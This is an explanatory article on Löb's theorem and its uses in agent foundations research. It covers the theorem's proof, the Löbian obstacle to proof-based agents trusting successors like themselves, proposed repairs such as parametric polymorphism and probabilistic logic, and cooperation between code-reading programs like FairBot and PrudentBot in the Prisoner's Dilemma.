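# Löb's theorem in agent foundations: self-trust, cooperation between programs, and spurious proofs

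## What Löb's theorem says and why it is true

Löb's theorem is a result in mathematical logic on what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Martin Löb published it in 1955 in a four-page paper, *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*. It has since become a standard tool in agent foundations, the study of idealised mathematical models of agents that reason and choose, and especially in the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's papers cited the theorem so often that Patrick LaVictoire wrote an introduction to explain why. MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains briefly that the theorem shows, in a basic form, the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world it reasons about.

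Löb's theorem has several consequences for agents that act on proofs. It stops such an agent from fully trusting a successor that reasons the same way, a problem called the Löbian obstacle. It also lets FairBot, a program that cooperates if it proves that its opponent will, cooperate with a copy of itself. In the 5-and-10 problem, it can lead an agent to take five dollars when it could take ten.

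### Sentences, truth and proof

A formal system consists of a precise language, some axioms, and rules for deriving further sentences. A proof is a finite list of sentences in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, so a computer can check it. The system used below is Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order axioms for the natural numbers. These axioms state a few facts about zero, successor, addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction.

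Kurt Gödel found a way for PA, a theory about numbers, to express facts about proofs as well. He assigned a code number to every string of symbols, including every sentence and proof. "The number n codes a proof of the sentence with number m" is then a relation between numbers. A program can check this relation, and PA has a formula for every relation that a program can check. Putting "there is an n such that" in front of the formula gives an arithmetical sentence that is true exactly when sentence number m has a proof. If m is the code number of φ, logicians write this sentence as □φ. As Wolfgang Schwarz points out in his textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency*, the notation is slightly misleading because □φ contains the code number of φ, not φ itself.

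It is easy to confuse a sentence, its truth, a proof of it, and a proof that it is provable. Let φ be "1+2=5". φ is a string of symbols whose truth depends on the numbers, and it is false. A proof of φ would be a list of sentences ending in φ, while a proof that φ is provable would be a different list, ending in □φ. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote in his post *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* (2008) that he first learned to make such distinctions rigorously by studying mathematical logic. The notation "⊢ φ" abbreviates "PA proves φ", which is a claim about PA from the outside, whereas □φ is a sentence in PA's own language.

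### The theorem

A system is sound if everything it proves is true. Nobody has found a false theorem of PA, and almost everyone who works with it believes it is sound. The natural way to express this belief inside PA is the soundness schema, which consists of the sentence □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ") for each sentence φ. If PA is sound, all of these sentences are true, and one would expect PA to prove many of them.

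Löb's theorem: if ⊢ □φ → φ, then ⊢ φ.

Peano arithmetic (PA) proves "if φ is provable in PA, then φ" only when it already proves φ. In those cases the conditional adds nothing, because it follows from φ alone.

An example from Yudkowsky's *(The Cartoon Guide to) Löb's Theorem* illustrates how odd this is. To show within PA that PA gets simple sums right, one would have to prove, among other things, "if 1+2=5 is provable, then 1+2=5". This claim looks modest, because it means only that PA would not prove 1+2=5 falsely. Yet if PA proved the claim, it would also prove 1+2=5. The same goes for Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. If PA proved "if Goldbach's conjecture is provable, then it is true", PA would also prove the conjecture.

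### The proof

The argument relies on three facts about the box, called the derivability conditions. Löb simplified them from a more complicated set that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays gave in 1939.

- Boxing: if ⊢ A, then ⊢ □A. Given an actual proof of A, checking it is a finite calculation with its code number, and PA proves the results of such calculations.
- Distribution: ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Write a proof of A → B and a proof of A one after the other, add B as a last line, and you have a proof of B.
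- Iteration: ⊢ □A → □□A. This is the boxing rule again, but now as a theorem of PA. Proving it takes, by Schwarz's estimate, about a dozen pages of tedious work.

Boxing applies only to theorems, so it does not provide the conditional A → □A, which would mean that if A is true, it has a proof.

The argument also needs, for a given sentence C, a Löb sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then C". PA has no expression for "this sentence", so Löb used a device of Gödel's. The formula "if the result of putting the number a into formula number a is provable, then C" has an open slot, a, and a code number of its own, k. Putting k into the slot gives a sentence about the result of putting k into formula number k, and that result is that same sentence. The construction works for any C, true or false. It gives ⊢ L ↔ (□L → C) but does not prove L.

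Now assume the hypothesis of the theorem, that ⊢ □C → C. Each line below is a theorem of PA.

1. L ↔ (□L → C), by the construction of L.
2. □(L → (□L → C)), by boxing one direction of line 1.
3. □L → □(□L → C), by distribution from line 2.
4. □L → (□□L → □C), by distribution again.
5. □L → □□L, by iteration.
6. □L → □C, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □C → C, by hypothesis.
8. □L → C, from lines 6 and 7.
9. L, because line 8 is exactly what L is equivalent to.
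10. □L, by boxing line 9.
11. C, from lines 8 and 10.

Lines 1 to 6 show, without using the hypothesis, that a proof of L would yield a proof of C. A proof of L gives both a proof of "if L is provable, then C" and a proof that L is provable, and together these prove C. The hypothesis comes in only at line 7, where it turns "C is provable" into C.

### The Santa Claus sentence

This looks like a fallacy, and it is closely related to a real one, Curry's paradox, which can be used to "prove" any conclusion. One version starts from the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose the sentence is true. Then its condition holds, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is exactly what the sentence says, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists. Löb included a version of the paradox at the end of his paper, at his referee's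 suggestion, and noted that it doesn't need the word "not".

L avoids the paradox because it is about provability in PA, whereas the Santa Claus sentence is about truth. We can always infer a sentence from the claim that it is true, and vice versa, but PA cannot in general prove □C → C. Without that hypothesis at line 7, the derivation gets no further than □L → □C, which is harmless. For instance, if C is "1+2=5", then L is equivalent to "L is not provable", since PA refutes C. This is Gödel's sentence, which is true and unprovable if PA is consistent.

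### Gödel's second theorem as a special case

The symbol ⊥ stands for a fixed contradiction, say "0=0 is false". PA is consistent if it does not prove ⊥, so the arithmetical sentence ¬□⊥ expresses PA's consistency. In classical logic, "not A" is equivalent to "if A, then ⊥", so ¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, an instance of the soundness schema. If PA proved ¬□⊥, it would also prove □⊥ → ⊥, and then by Löb's theorem it would prove ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

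The derivation also explains why PA cannot prove "if 1+2=5 is provable, then 1+2=5". PA proves that 1+2≠5, so if it also proved this claim, it would prove that 1+2=5 has no proof. An inconsistent system proves everything, so a system with even one unprovable sentence is consistent. PA would therefore prove its own consistency.

Adding the axiom that PA is consistent to PA gives a theory called PA+1. But the derivability conditions also hold for PA+1, with the box now standing for provability in PA+1, so PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency. The same is true of PA+2 and each later theory built this way.

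### From Henkin's question to the Cartoon Guide

Löb's theorem grew out of a question that Leon Henkin posed in the problem section of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 1952. He asked whether a system proves a sentence that expresses its own provability or leaves it undecided. The answer is nearly forced for Gödel's sentence, which expresses its own unprovability, but for Henkin's sentence H neither answer leads to any obvious trouble.

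*The Henkin Sentence* (Halbach and Visser, 2014) recounts what followed. Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on the formula used to express provability, and produced one formula that made the sentence provable and another that made it refutable. Henkin objected that these formulas were contrived. One of them expressed "provable or equal to q", for a particular number q, which means something different from "provable" even if it holds of the same sentences. Löb then settled the question for the standard formula. Since ⊢ H ↔ □H, we have ⊢ □H → H, and so ⊢ H by Löb's theorem. His first draft covered only Henkin's sentence, and the anonymous referee suggested the general theorem. When Visser asked him many years later, Henkin confirmed that he had been the referee.

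Yudkowsky brought the theorem into discussions of AI in 2008 with a cartoon proof he had worked out with Marcello Herreshoff. In the post introducing the proof, he remarked in parentheses that an inability to trust a proof system just like one's own "may be an issue for self-modifying AIs". He also summed up the theorem in a slogan: "a mathematical system cannot assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent."

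A reader of the forum LessWrong, in *Why do the Sequences say that "Löb's Theorem shows …"?* (2023), doubted that the theorem directly asserts that PA cannot assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent. The theorem doesn't state this directly, but it does imply it. PA cannot express "everything PA proves is true" in a single sentence, because no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth (Tarski's theorem). The closest PA could come to asserting its soundness is to prove every instance of □φ → φ, including the one for 1+2=5. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove 1+2=5 and be inconsistent.

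The exact theorem is more precise than the slogan because it applies to each sentence separately. PA can safely prove □φ → φ when φ is 2+2=4, but proving even one instance for a sentence that PA refutes would make PA inconsistent. The word "own" also matters. If PA is sound, we can add every instance of □φ → φ to it as an axiom, with the box still standing for provability in PA, and the enlarged system will be consistent because all the new axioms are true. These axioms express the soundness of PA, but not of the enlarged system. The system becomes inconsistent only when the box in the new axioms stands for provability in the enlarged system, new axioms included. None of this is a reason to doubt that PA is sound, since the schema can be true without PA proving it.

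### A proof that 2=1

Yudkowsky's post ends with a puzzle. By the deduction theorem, if F follows from PA together with an extra premise H, then PA alone proves H → F. By Löb's theorem, whenever we have □C → C, we can prove C. So PA seems to prove (□C → C) → C for every C. But (X → Y) → Y implies "if not X, then Y". Hence ¬□C → C, which means that every sentence that lacks a proof is true. Since there is no proof that 2=1, it follows that 2=1.

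The mistake lies in "whenever we have". Löb's theorem assumes that PA proves □C → C. The deduction theorem instead requires a derivation of C from PA with □C → C as an additional premise. If we read the eleven lines above as such a derivation, every step is valid through line 9, which is L. Line 10 then boxes L. But □L means that PA proves L, and L now rests on a premise that PA may not prove, so the boxing rule does not apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Provability Logic* states the same restriction for derivations in modal logic, where only a line derived without assumptions may be boxed. Two commenters on Yudkowsky's post, Douglas Knight and Larry D'Anna, identified the corresponding step in the Guide's ten-line version, and Yudkowsky confirmed that they were right.

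Letting the box stand for provability in PA plus the premise does not save the argument. It fixes line 10, but line 7 no longer follows, because the premise connects C only with provability in PA.

There is a correct way to state Löb's theorem inside PA, and it keeps a box around both halves:

⊢ □(□C → C) → □C.

Let S be the formula □(□C → C) → □C. When C is 2=1, S means that if PA proves "if 2=1 is provable, then 2=1", then PA proves 2=1. This implication is true and harmless. To prove S, suppose □S and □(□C → C). Iteration gives □□(□C → C). Distribution with □S then gives □□C, and distribution with □(□C → C) gives □C. So ⊢ □S → S, and ⊢ S follows by Löb's theorem.

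Gödel-Löb provability logic, or GL, is the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not" with a box that obeys boxing and distribution, and with this internal form, □(□A → A) → □A, as an axiom. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every arithmetical sentence of that form, so questions about the box alone can be answered in GL, without arithmetic. A program can decide whether GL proves a formula, which is impossible in general for PA. *A primer on provability logic*, written for MIRI's line of research, recommends GL for reasoning about agents that know each other's source code.

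### When a proof makes itself true

In ordinary mathematics, a proof has no influence on its subject. Proving 1+2=5 would not make it true, so there is no independent way to prove "if 1+2=5 is provable, then 1+2=5". Programs that act on proofs are different, because the provability of a sentence about such a program can make the sentence true. For example, a program might search through the proofs of PA one by one and press a button if it finds a proof of φ, the sentence "this program presses the button". It follows from the code that if φ is provable, the program presses the button. PA can prove this implication, □φ → φ, so by Löb's theorem PA also proves φ. The search therefore eventually finds a proof of φ, and the program presses the button.

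## Why a proof-based agent cannot fully trust a successor like itself

An agent that can rewrite its own program has to judge, before it makes a change, whether the new version will serve its goals. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003) rewrites part of its code once its internal proof searcher has shown that the change is worth making. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked what happens when the new version also acts on proofs. An agent "tiles" if it approves of building successors of its own design, generation after generation, the way identical tiles cover a floor, but the most obvious design does not tile.

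### The step that fails

The agent in their model has a goal G, which any outcome either meets or fails to meet. It reasons in a theory T at least as strong as PA, and it takes an action b only if it finds a proof in T that b → G. (An agent with an all-or-nothing goal like this one also escapes the 5-and-10 problem.) One of its possible actions is to build a successor with the same goal, the same theory and the same rule. To approve of this, it has to prove in T that whatever the successor does will meet G. The natural argument goes like this:

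1. If the successor takes action b, then T proves b → G.
2. If the successor takes action b, then b → G is true.
3. If the successor takes action b, then G is met.

The agent can prove line 1 by reading the successor's code, and line 3 follows from line 2. But to get from line 1 to line 2, the agent needs the conditional □(b → G) → (b → G) for every action b the successor might take. These conditionals are instances of the soundness schema for T. By Löb's theorem, T proves them only for actions it already proves safe.

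In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's example, an agent can write numbers in two registers. A pair with sum 8 and product 12 pays $20, leaving the registers untouched pays $0, and anything else costs $1000. Suppose the successor will write a pair only after proving that it pays $20, and the first agent only wants to be sure of not losing money. The first agent then has to rule out, among other things, that the successor writes 3 and 5. Their sum is right, so the successor would write them if T proved that 3×5=12. If T is consistent, it does not prove this, but it also cannot prove that no such proof exists, just as PA cannot prove that 1+2=5 has no proof.

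With numbers this small, the agent can avoid the problem by finding the winning pair, 2 and 6, itself, or by running the successor's program to see what it writes. It can do neither when the successor is the better reasoner, which is usually the reason for building it. If an agent could predict in detail what a smarter successor would do, it would already be as smart. MIRI calls this the Vingean principle, and it means that the agent has to rely on abstract facts about how the successor chooses. The Löbian obstacle arises here because the agent has to trust proofs it has not seen yet. If the successor provides a finished proof, the agent can check it line by line and accept the conclusion.

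According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), the same problem also affects the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy. In these logics, □φ means "the agent believes φ". They commonly assume that the agent believes every theorem, draws simple inferences, and believes that it holds the beliefs it has. These are the three derivability conditions again, so Löb's theorem follows once the agent can form self-referential sentences like L. Some of the logics also assume that a rational agent never believes a contradiction, written □⊥ → ⊥. By Löb's theorem, those logics can then prove ⊥.

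### Trusting only the weaker

An agent can trust a successor whose theory is weaker than its own. Let T+1 be T with the whole soundness schema for T added as axioms. This adds more than the step from PA to PA+1, which adds only the consistency of PA. An agent that uses T+1 can get from line 1 to line 2 for a successor that uses T. An agent that uses T+2 can approve a successor that uses T+1, and so on.

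Starting with a stronger theory does not help much. The theory T+ω combines all of T+1, T+2, T+3 and so on, and the construction continues to T+α for larger ordinals α (numbers that extend counting beyond the finite). An agent that uses T+ω can approve a successor that uses T+n, for any finite n. But it has to pick some n, and if it picks a million, at most a million further generations can follow. The chain of successors ends after finitely many generations from any starting point, because every strictly descending sequence of ordinals is finite. The last agent uses plain T and cannot approve any successor of this kind.

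Each generation has to accept fewer principles of reasoning than the one before, which is a strange position for an agent that wants to improve itself. A full solution would let an agent approve successors as strong as itself for any number of generations, without predicting their actions or believing anything false. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper contains two partial solutions.

### An endless chain and the procrastination paradox

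Any descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so one idea is to use an infinite sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, ... instead, in which each theory proves the soundness of the next. Without a restriction this leads to a contradiction, so in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's version Tₙ contains the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁ only on the condition that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. For any particular n, checking the condition is a finite calculation, so Tₙ proves the soundness of Tₙ₊₁. PA cannot prove that the condition holds for every n, because this would amount to proving that ZF is consistent, and this limitation is enough to keep the theories consistent, provided that ZF is.

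The drawback is that an agent using T₀ believes that ZF is inconsistent, which almost no mathematician believes. If we add to T₀ the assumption that ZF is consistent, all the guards are satisfied at once and the contradiction returns. T₀ therefore refutes that assumption.

The procrastination paradox shows how such a belief can cause harm. Imagine an infinite series of agents, one for each moment, each of which can press a button. An agent gets utility 1 if it or any later agent presses the button, and 0 otherwise. Each follows the rule "if I can prove that a later agent will press the button, I do nothing; otherwise I press it". Suppose that each agent also trusts the next one's proofs. Agent 5 reasons that agent 6 will either press the button or have proved that a later agent will. Either way, agent 5 concludes that someone after it will press the button, so it does nothing. Every other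 agent reasons in the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

Each agent in this story has proved something false, as agents that use the guarded theories do. They can believe without contradiction that somebody will press the button, because they also believe that some number codes a contradiction in ZF. At that number the guard would stop an agent from trusting its successor, and the agent might press the button itself. If ZF is consistent, no such number exists, so the agents keep trusting their successors and nobody presses the button. Agents on a descending chain of ordinals do get the button pressed, because the last one has no successor to rely on, but their chain has to end.

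The procrastination paradox needs infinitely many agents, but the discussion under the post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives one reason to worry about it anyway. A human sees immediately that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it, so a formal theory in which this doesn't follow has not captured how people reason. The discussion also includes the doubt that the paradox is hard to take seriously, because so many ways of reasoning break down in infinite settings and such settings seem so unlikely. A possible remedy is to give later actions less and less weight, as discounting does, so that delay makes the outcome less valuable. But this excludes some preferences that people might have. For a long enough time t, a civilisation that lasts for t steps and then dies would have to count as almost as good as one that lasts forever.

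Another way to avoid the false belief is to trust later agents about less. *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein 2013) describes a chain that Benja Fallenstein and Paul Christiano worked out at a MIRI workshop. It uses nearly the same guard, with ZFC (ZF plus the axiom of choice), but the guarded claim in Tₙ is only that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, these theories are sound as well as consistent.

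Consistency is enough to ensure that a theory extending PA is right when it proves that every number passes some mechanical check. If some number failed the check, PA could verify the failure, so a theory that extends PA and proved the claim would be inconsistent. An agent can therefore trust its successor with a goal such as "do not destroy the world", provided that a program can check, for each time t, whether the world still exists. The trust does not extend to "somebody will eventually press the button", because no single counterexample can refute that claim. From some point on, the theories also all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength, so in that respect they stop getting weaker.

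### Safe for κ steps

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other repair, parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same theory. It adds a symbol κ to the language, which stands for an unspecified natural number. The theory also assumes that if κ is greater than 0 and the theory itself proves a statement about κ, then the statement is true of κ−1. Löb's theorem doesn't apply to this weakened form of self-trust, because the statement proved is about κ and the statement inferred from the proof is about κ−1.

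We can show that this is consistent by induction on κ. When κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true. If all the axioms are true when κ is 7, for example, then so are all the theorems, and this makes the axioms true when κ is 8.

An agent with this theory acts when it can prove that an action keeps G satisfied for κ steps. Suppose it builds a copy of itself that takes over one step later. The copy will act only on a proof that G stays satisfied for κ steps. From this, the agent can conclude that G will stay satisfied for κ−1 steps after the handover, and adding the step before the handover gives κ steps. So the agent can approve of the copy, and the copy can likewise approve of a further copy. The theory never gets weaker and entails nothing false. The agents also can't put off pressing the button forever, because the number of steps they can guarantee falls by one with each handover.

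The agents can prove that they will be safe for κ steps, but not that they will be safe at all times. From outside the theory, we can see that its theorems hold for every value of κ, and hence that the agents will always be safe. The agents cannot use this argument because it assumes the full soundness of their theory. A similar limit appears in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), which cites the Löbian obstacle and requires only approximate trust in a successor over a bounded period.

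### Probability in place of proof

A reasoner that is never quite certain might avoid the problem. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, although, as Demski, Hsia and Rapoport note in *Understanding Trust* (2025), he did not show that probabilistic agents tile. One step of the proof that fails is distribution. If A → B and A each have a probability of at least 99%, it follows only that B has a probability of at least 98%. The proof needs the box around C to be as strong as the box in the hypothesis □C → C. With probabilities, it can be weaker, and then the hypothesis does not apply.

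*Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (Christiano et al., 2013) describes a concrete system of this kind. It assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences about its own probabilities, and it is almost right about itself. If the probability of φ lies strictly between two fractions a and b, the system is certain that it does. The bounds are strict to allow for paradoxical sentences. A sentence that amounts to "my probability is below one half" gets a probability of exactly one half, and the system is never sure on which side of one half that probability falls. But no program can compute these probabilities.

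The system also fails the procrastination paradox, for a reason that is easier to see with reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is a related device that answers questions about randomized programs, including programs that consult the oracle. *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* requires each agent to press the button if the probability that a later agent will press it is less than 1. Suppose the probability that agent 5 or a later agent presses it were less than 1. Then the probability for the later agents alone would also be less than 1, so agent 5 would have to press it, and the probability that it is pressed would be 1. This contradiction means the oracle must assign probability 1 to the button being pressed. No agent then has to press it, and the oracle's answers are consistent with no agent ever pressing it.

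Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, comes closer to something a computer could run. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to sentences and revises them as it has more time to compute. The central requirement is that if the probabilities are used as prices for bets, no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. As a result, the inductor comes to defer to its own later beliefs. Roughly, if it supposes that it will one day give a sentence a probability above 70%, it gives the sentence about that much now. Löb's theorem rules out this kind of self-trust for proofs, but logical induction provides it only for beliefs, and a theory of tiling also has to explain how an agent chooses.

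### Trust as not wanting to interfere

Demski and colleagues define trust by what an agent would choose to do. An agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. In the original version of UDT, an agent considers one situation at a time and takes the action with the highest expected utility, calculated from its prior, the probabilities it started with. The agent therefore does what it would have wanted to commit to in advance, which suggests that it shouldn't need to bind its later self.

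Their Theorem 3 states that, under five assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself.

- *Limited Self-Modification:* a self-modifying action changes what the agent does in exactly one other situation, and it cannot put another self-modification there.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness:* modifying itself is worth the same as only pretending to, if the agent was going to act in the new way in any case.
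- *Faith in Joint Argmax:* consider pairs of actions, one for the present situation and one for the other. The agent expects to do at least as well with "whatever the best pair contains" in the other situation as with the best pair written out explicitly.
- *Action Coordination:* the agent is certain that the action that looks best in the other situation taken alone also belongs to the best pair.
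- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure:* the agent is certain that it will choose by UDT in the other situation, though it need not know what it will choose.

The proof uses these in order. Fairness implies that a self-modification is worth no more than the best pair of actions. Faith in the argmax lets the agent replace the explicit action in the other situation with the description "whatever the best pair contains". Action coordination implies that UDT would choose this action there anyway. The agent knows that it follows UDT, so it gains nothing by forcing that choice.

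Action Coordination rules out a known weakness of this version of UDT. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too and get only $5, so it would have good reason to modify itself.

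The theorem is consistent with the Vingean principle because the agent doesn't have to know its future actions. But Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches and the limits on self-modification "obviously severe". They acknowledge that Faith in Joint Argmax comes close to breaking the principle, because the agent has to know how good its choice will be, or overestimate it, before it knows the choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The proof also needs self-referential probabilities, which Christiano's system would supply, but nobody can compute that system. Logical induction in its existing form does not support a suitable version of UDT. Finally, the theorem shows only that the agent "never strictly prefers" to modify itself, so an indifferent agent might still do so.

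An unsigned follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, loosens the chess-move assumption by allowing the agent to misjudge the value by some amount ε. The error doesn't grow through the proof, so the agent prefers a self-modification by at most ε. The follow-up argues that the average error shrinks to zero if the agent learns from many rounds of the same problem. The argument needs new assumptions, including that the agent's action in one situation carries no information about its action in the other.

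### Does trust need a proof of soundness?

Some people think that the Löbian obstacle rests on a bad definition of trust, one under which no agent can trust itself. Humans rely on their own reasoning every day without having proved it sound. Whether a system's theorems are true depends on how its symbols relate to the world, and no system can settle this from the inside, so every reasoner has to assume that its theorems are true. An agent that acts on its own proofs in T already makes this assumption, so on this view it has no reason to reject a proof in T just because another agent found it.

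This is a fair reply to anyone who concludes that a logical agent cannot reasonably rely on its own mind. But it does not help the agent in the model, which builds a successor only if T proves that doing so will meet G. An assumption that does not change what the agent can prove cannot lead it to build a successor. If the assumption is added to T as a set of axioms, the agent uses T+1 and can trust only successors that use T.

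It could also become a new rule of action, such as "building a successor that follows these same rules counts as meeting G". That would let the agent build copies of itself. But it would also allow procrastination again, because each copy could satisfy the rule by building another copy, and G might never be met.

The objection works better for a successor that only hands over proofs. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the logician Nik Weaver proposed a similar arrangement in which the second agent can think but not act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The first agent keeps control over what happens, but it must take part in every decision, so it cannot leave the successor to work alone.

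MIRI studied agents that base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs because it considered them the best formal model available of how an agent could reason about a successor whose actions it cannot foresee. It thought real agents were unlikely to rely entirely on proofs, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not predict that the difficulty would stop anyone from building AI.

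## How programs that read each other's code can prove their way to cooperation

Löb's theorem stops a proof-based agent from fully trusting a copy of itself, but it can also make two such agents cooperate. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so standard game theory predicts that both will defect, although both would do better if both cooperated. In the one-shot version, the players choose only once, so neither can reward or punish the other later.

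Suppose instead that each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's source code before it chooses. Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Two programs that always defect are an equilibrium. So are two copies of CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots get 2 each, and a player who switched to any other program would face defection and get at most 1.

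This kind of cooperation is brittle. Critch (2016) notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that such a program will defect against a copy of itself that differs only by one extra comment in the code. A program would do better to look at what its opponent does, for example by running the opponent's code. But if two programs run each other to find this out, neither ever finishes.

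Caspar Oesterheld (2019) avoided this regress with a little randomness. If each program cooperates outright with a probability of 5%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result, the chain of simulations is 20 programs long on average. The last program cooperates, and all the others copy it. The drawback is that a program that always defects gets an average of 1.1 instead of 1, because its opponent cooperates outright 5% of the time. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2025) worked out which equilibria such programs can reach. According to Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, supporters of simulation consider it more robust and "less mind-bending" than the main alternative, looking for a proof.

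### FairBot

FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. It cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and defects against DefectBot, which always defects. It is much harder to see what two FairBots do against each other, since each one's move seems to depend on the other's. Critch has seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try to answer this, and all of them, Critch included, got it wrong at first.

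Two FairBots cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft, and Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, extended the proof to two FairBots with different source code. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". PA proves each of these lines:

1. (□A → B) and (□B → A), from the code of the two programs.
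2. (□A and □B) → (A and B), from line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. A and B, by Löb's theorem.

Mutual defection would have been equally consistent with the two programs' rules. They cooperate because FairBot defects by default and cooperates if it proves that the other program cooperates. If two programs instead cooperate by default and defect if they prove that the other defects, the same argument shows that both defect.

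Barasz and colleagues call FairBot's cooperation robust because it does not depend on identical code. The two programs can use different formal systems, as long as both include a common core in which the five lines hold. They also call FairBot unexploitable because it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Two FairBots therefore form a program equilibrium, since a player who switched to a program that defects would get only 1.

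The guarantee that FairBot can't be exploited assumes that its formal system is sound, at least about what programs do. Suppose a FairBot uses PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, and its opponent cooperates if PA proves a contradiction and defects otherwise. This FairBot proves that its opponent will cooperate, so it cooperates, and the opponent defects.

### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 2 against CooperateBot, though it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw, and give the example of a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could gain a small chance of a bigger outbreak by mutating and putting the person in hospital, but it doesn't. Formally, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus acts as CooperateBot, but people don't feel obliged to cooperate in return by infecting their friends.

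Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

The second condition excludes CooperateBot. Some test of this kind is necessary because a program that checks only how its opponent treats it cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, since both provably cooperate. Each cell below gives the actions (C for cooperate, D for defect) and then the payoffs, with the row program first.

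| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C, C: 2, 2 | C, D: 0, 3 | C, C: 2, 2 | C, D: 0, 3 |
| DefectBot | D, C: 3, 0 | D, D: 1, 1 | D, D: 1, 1 | D, D: 1, 1 |
| FairBot | C, C: 2, 2 | D, D: 1, 1 | C, C: 2, 2 | C, C: 2, 2 |
| PrudentBot | D, C: 3, 0 | D, D: 1, 1 | C, C: 2, 2 | C, C: 2, 2 |

### Working out what two programs do

All four programs are modal agents. A modal agent's action depends only on what is provable about how its opponent acts against it or against simpler modal agents. GL, the logic of provability, can express any modal agent's behaviour as a formula, so the table can be filled in mechanically.

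The method evaluates each sentence at heights 0, 1, 2 and so on. "And", "not" and "if" work as usual at each height, and □φ holds at a height if φ holds at all lower heights. No height is below 0, so □φ holds at height 0 for every φ, as if PA were inconsistent. At height 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, and so on. The value of a sentence about modal agents eventually stops changing, and its final value is the true one. PA proves the sentence if it holds at every height, and PA+1 proves it if it holds at every height from 1 up.

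| Sentence | Height 0 | Height 1 | Height 2 | Height 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot cooperates with FairBot | true | true | true | true |
| FairBot cooperates with DefectBot | true | false | false | false |
| PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot | true | true | true | true |
| PrudentBot cooperates with CooperateBot | true | true | false | false |

For two FairBots, A holds at a height if B holds at all lower heights, and vice versa. Both hold at height 0 because there are no lower heights, so both hold at height 1, and so on for every height.

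The second row shows why PrudentBot needs PA+1. FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA cannot prove this because the statement is false at height 0. FairBot would cooperate if PA proved the false statement that DefectBot cooperates, and PA cannot rule this out without proving its own consistency. PA+1 can prove that FairBot defects, because its theorems only need to hold from height 1 up. If PrudentBot used PA for both checks, the second check would fail for FairBot and for PrudentBot itself, and PrudentBot would defect against both.

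### No program is best against everyone

For any particular program, someone can design an opponent that punishes it. TrollBot, for example, cooperates with a program if PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 against TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot get 1. Barasz and colleagues show that for any two modal agents that behave differently, some third modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. They say that nobody should expect to meet a TrollBot in practice.

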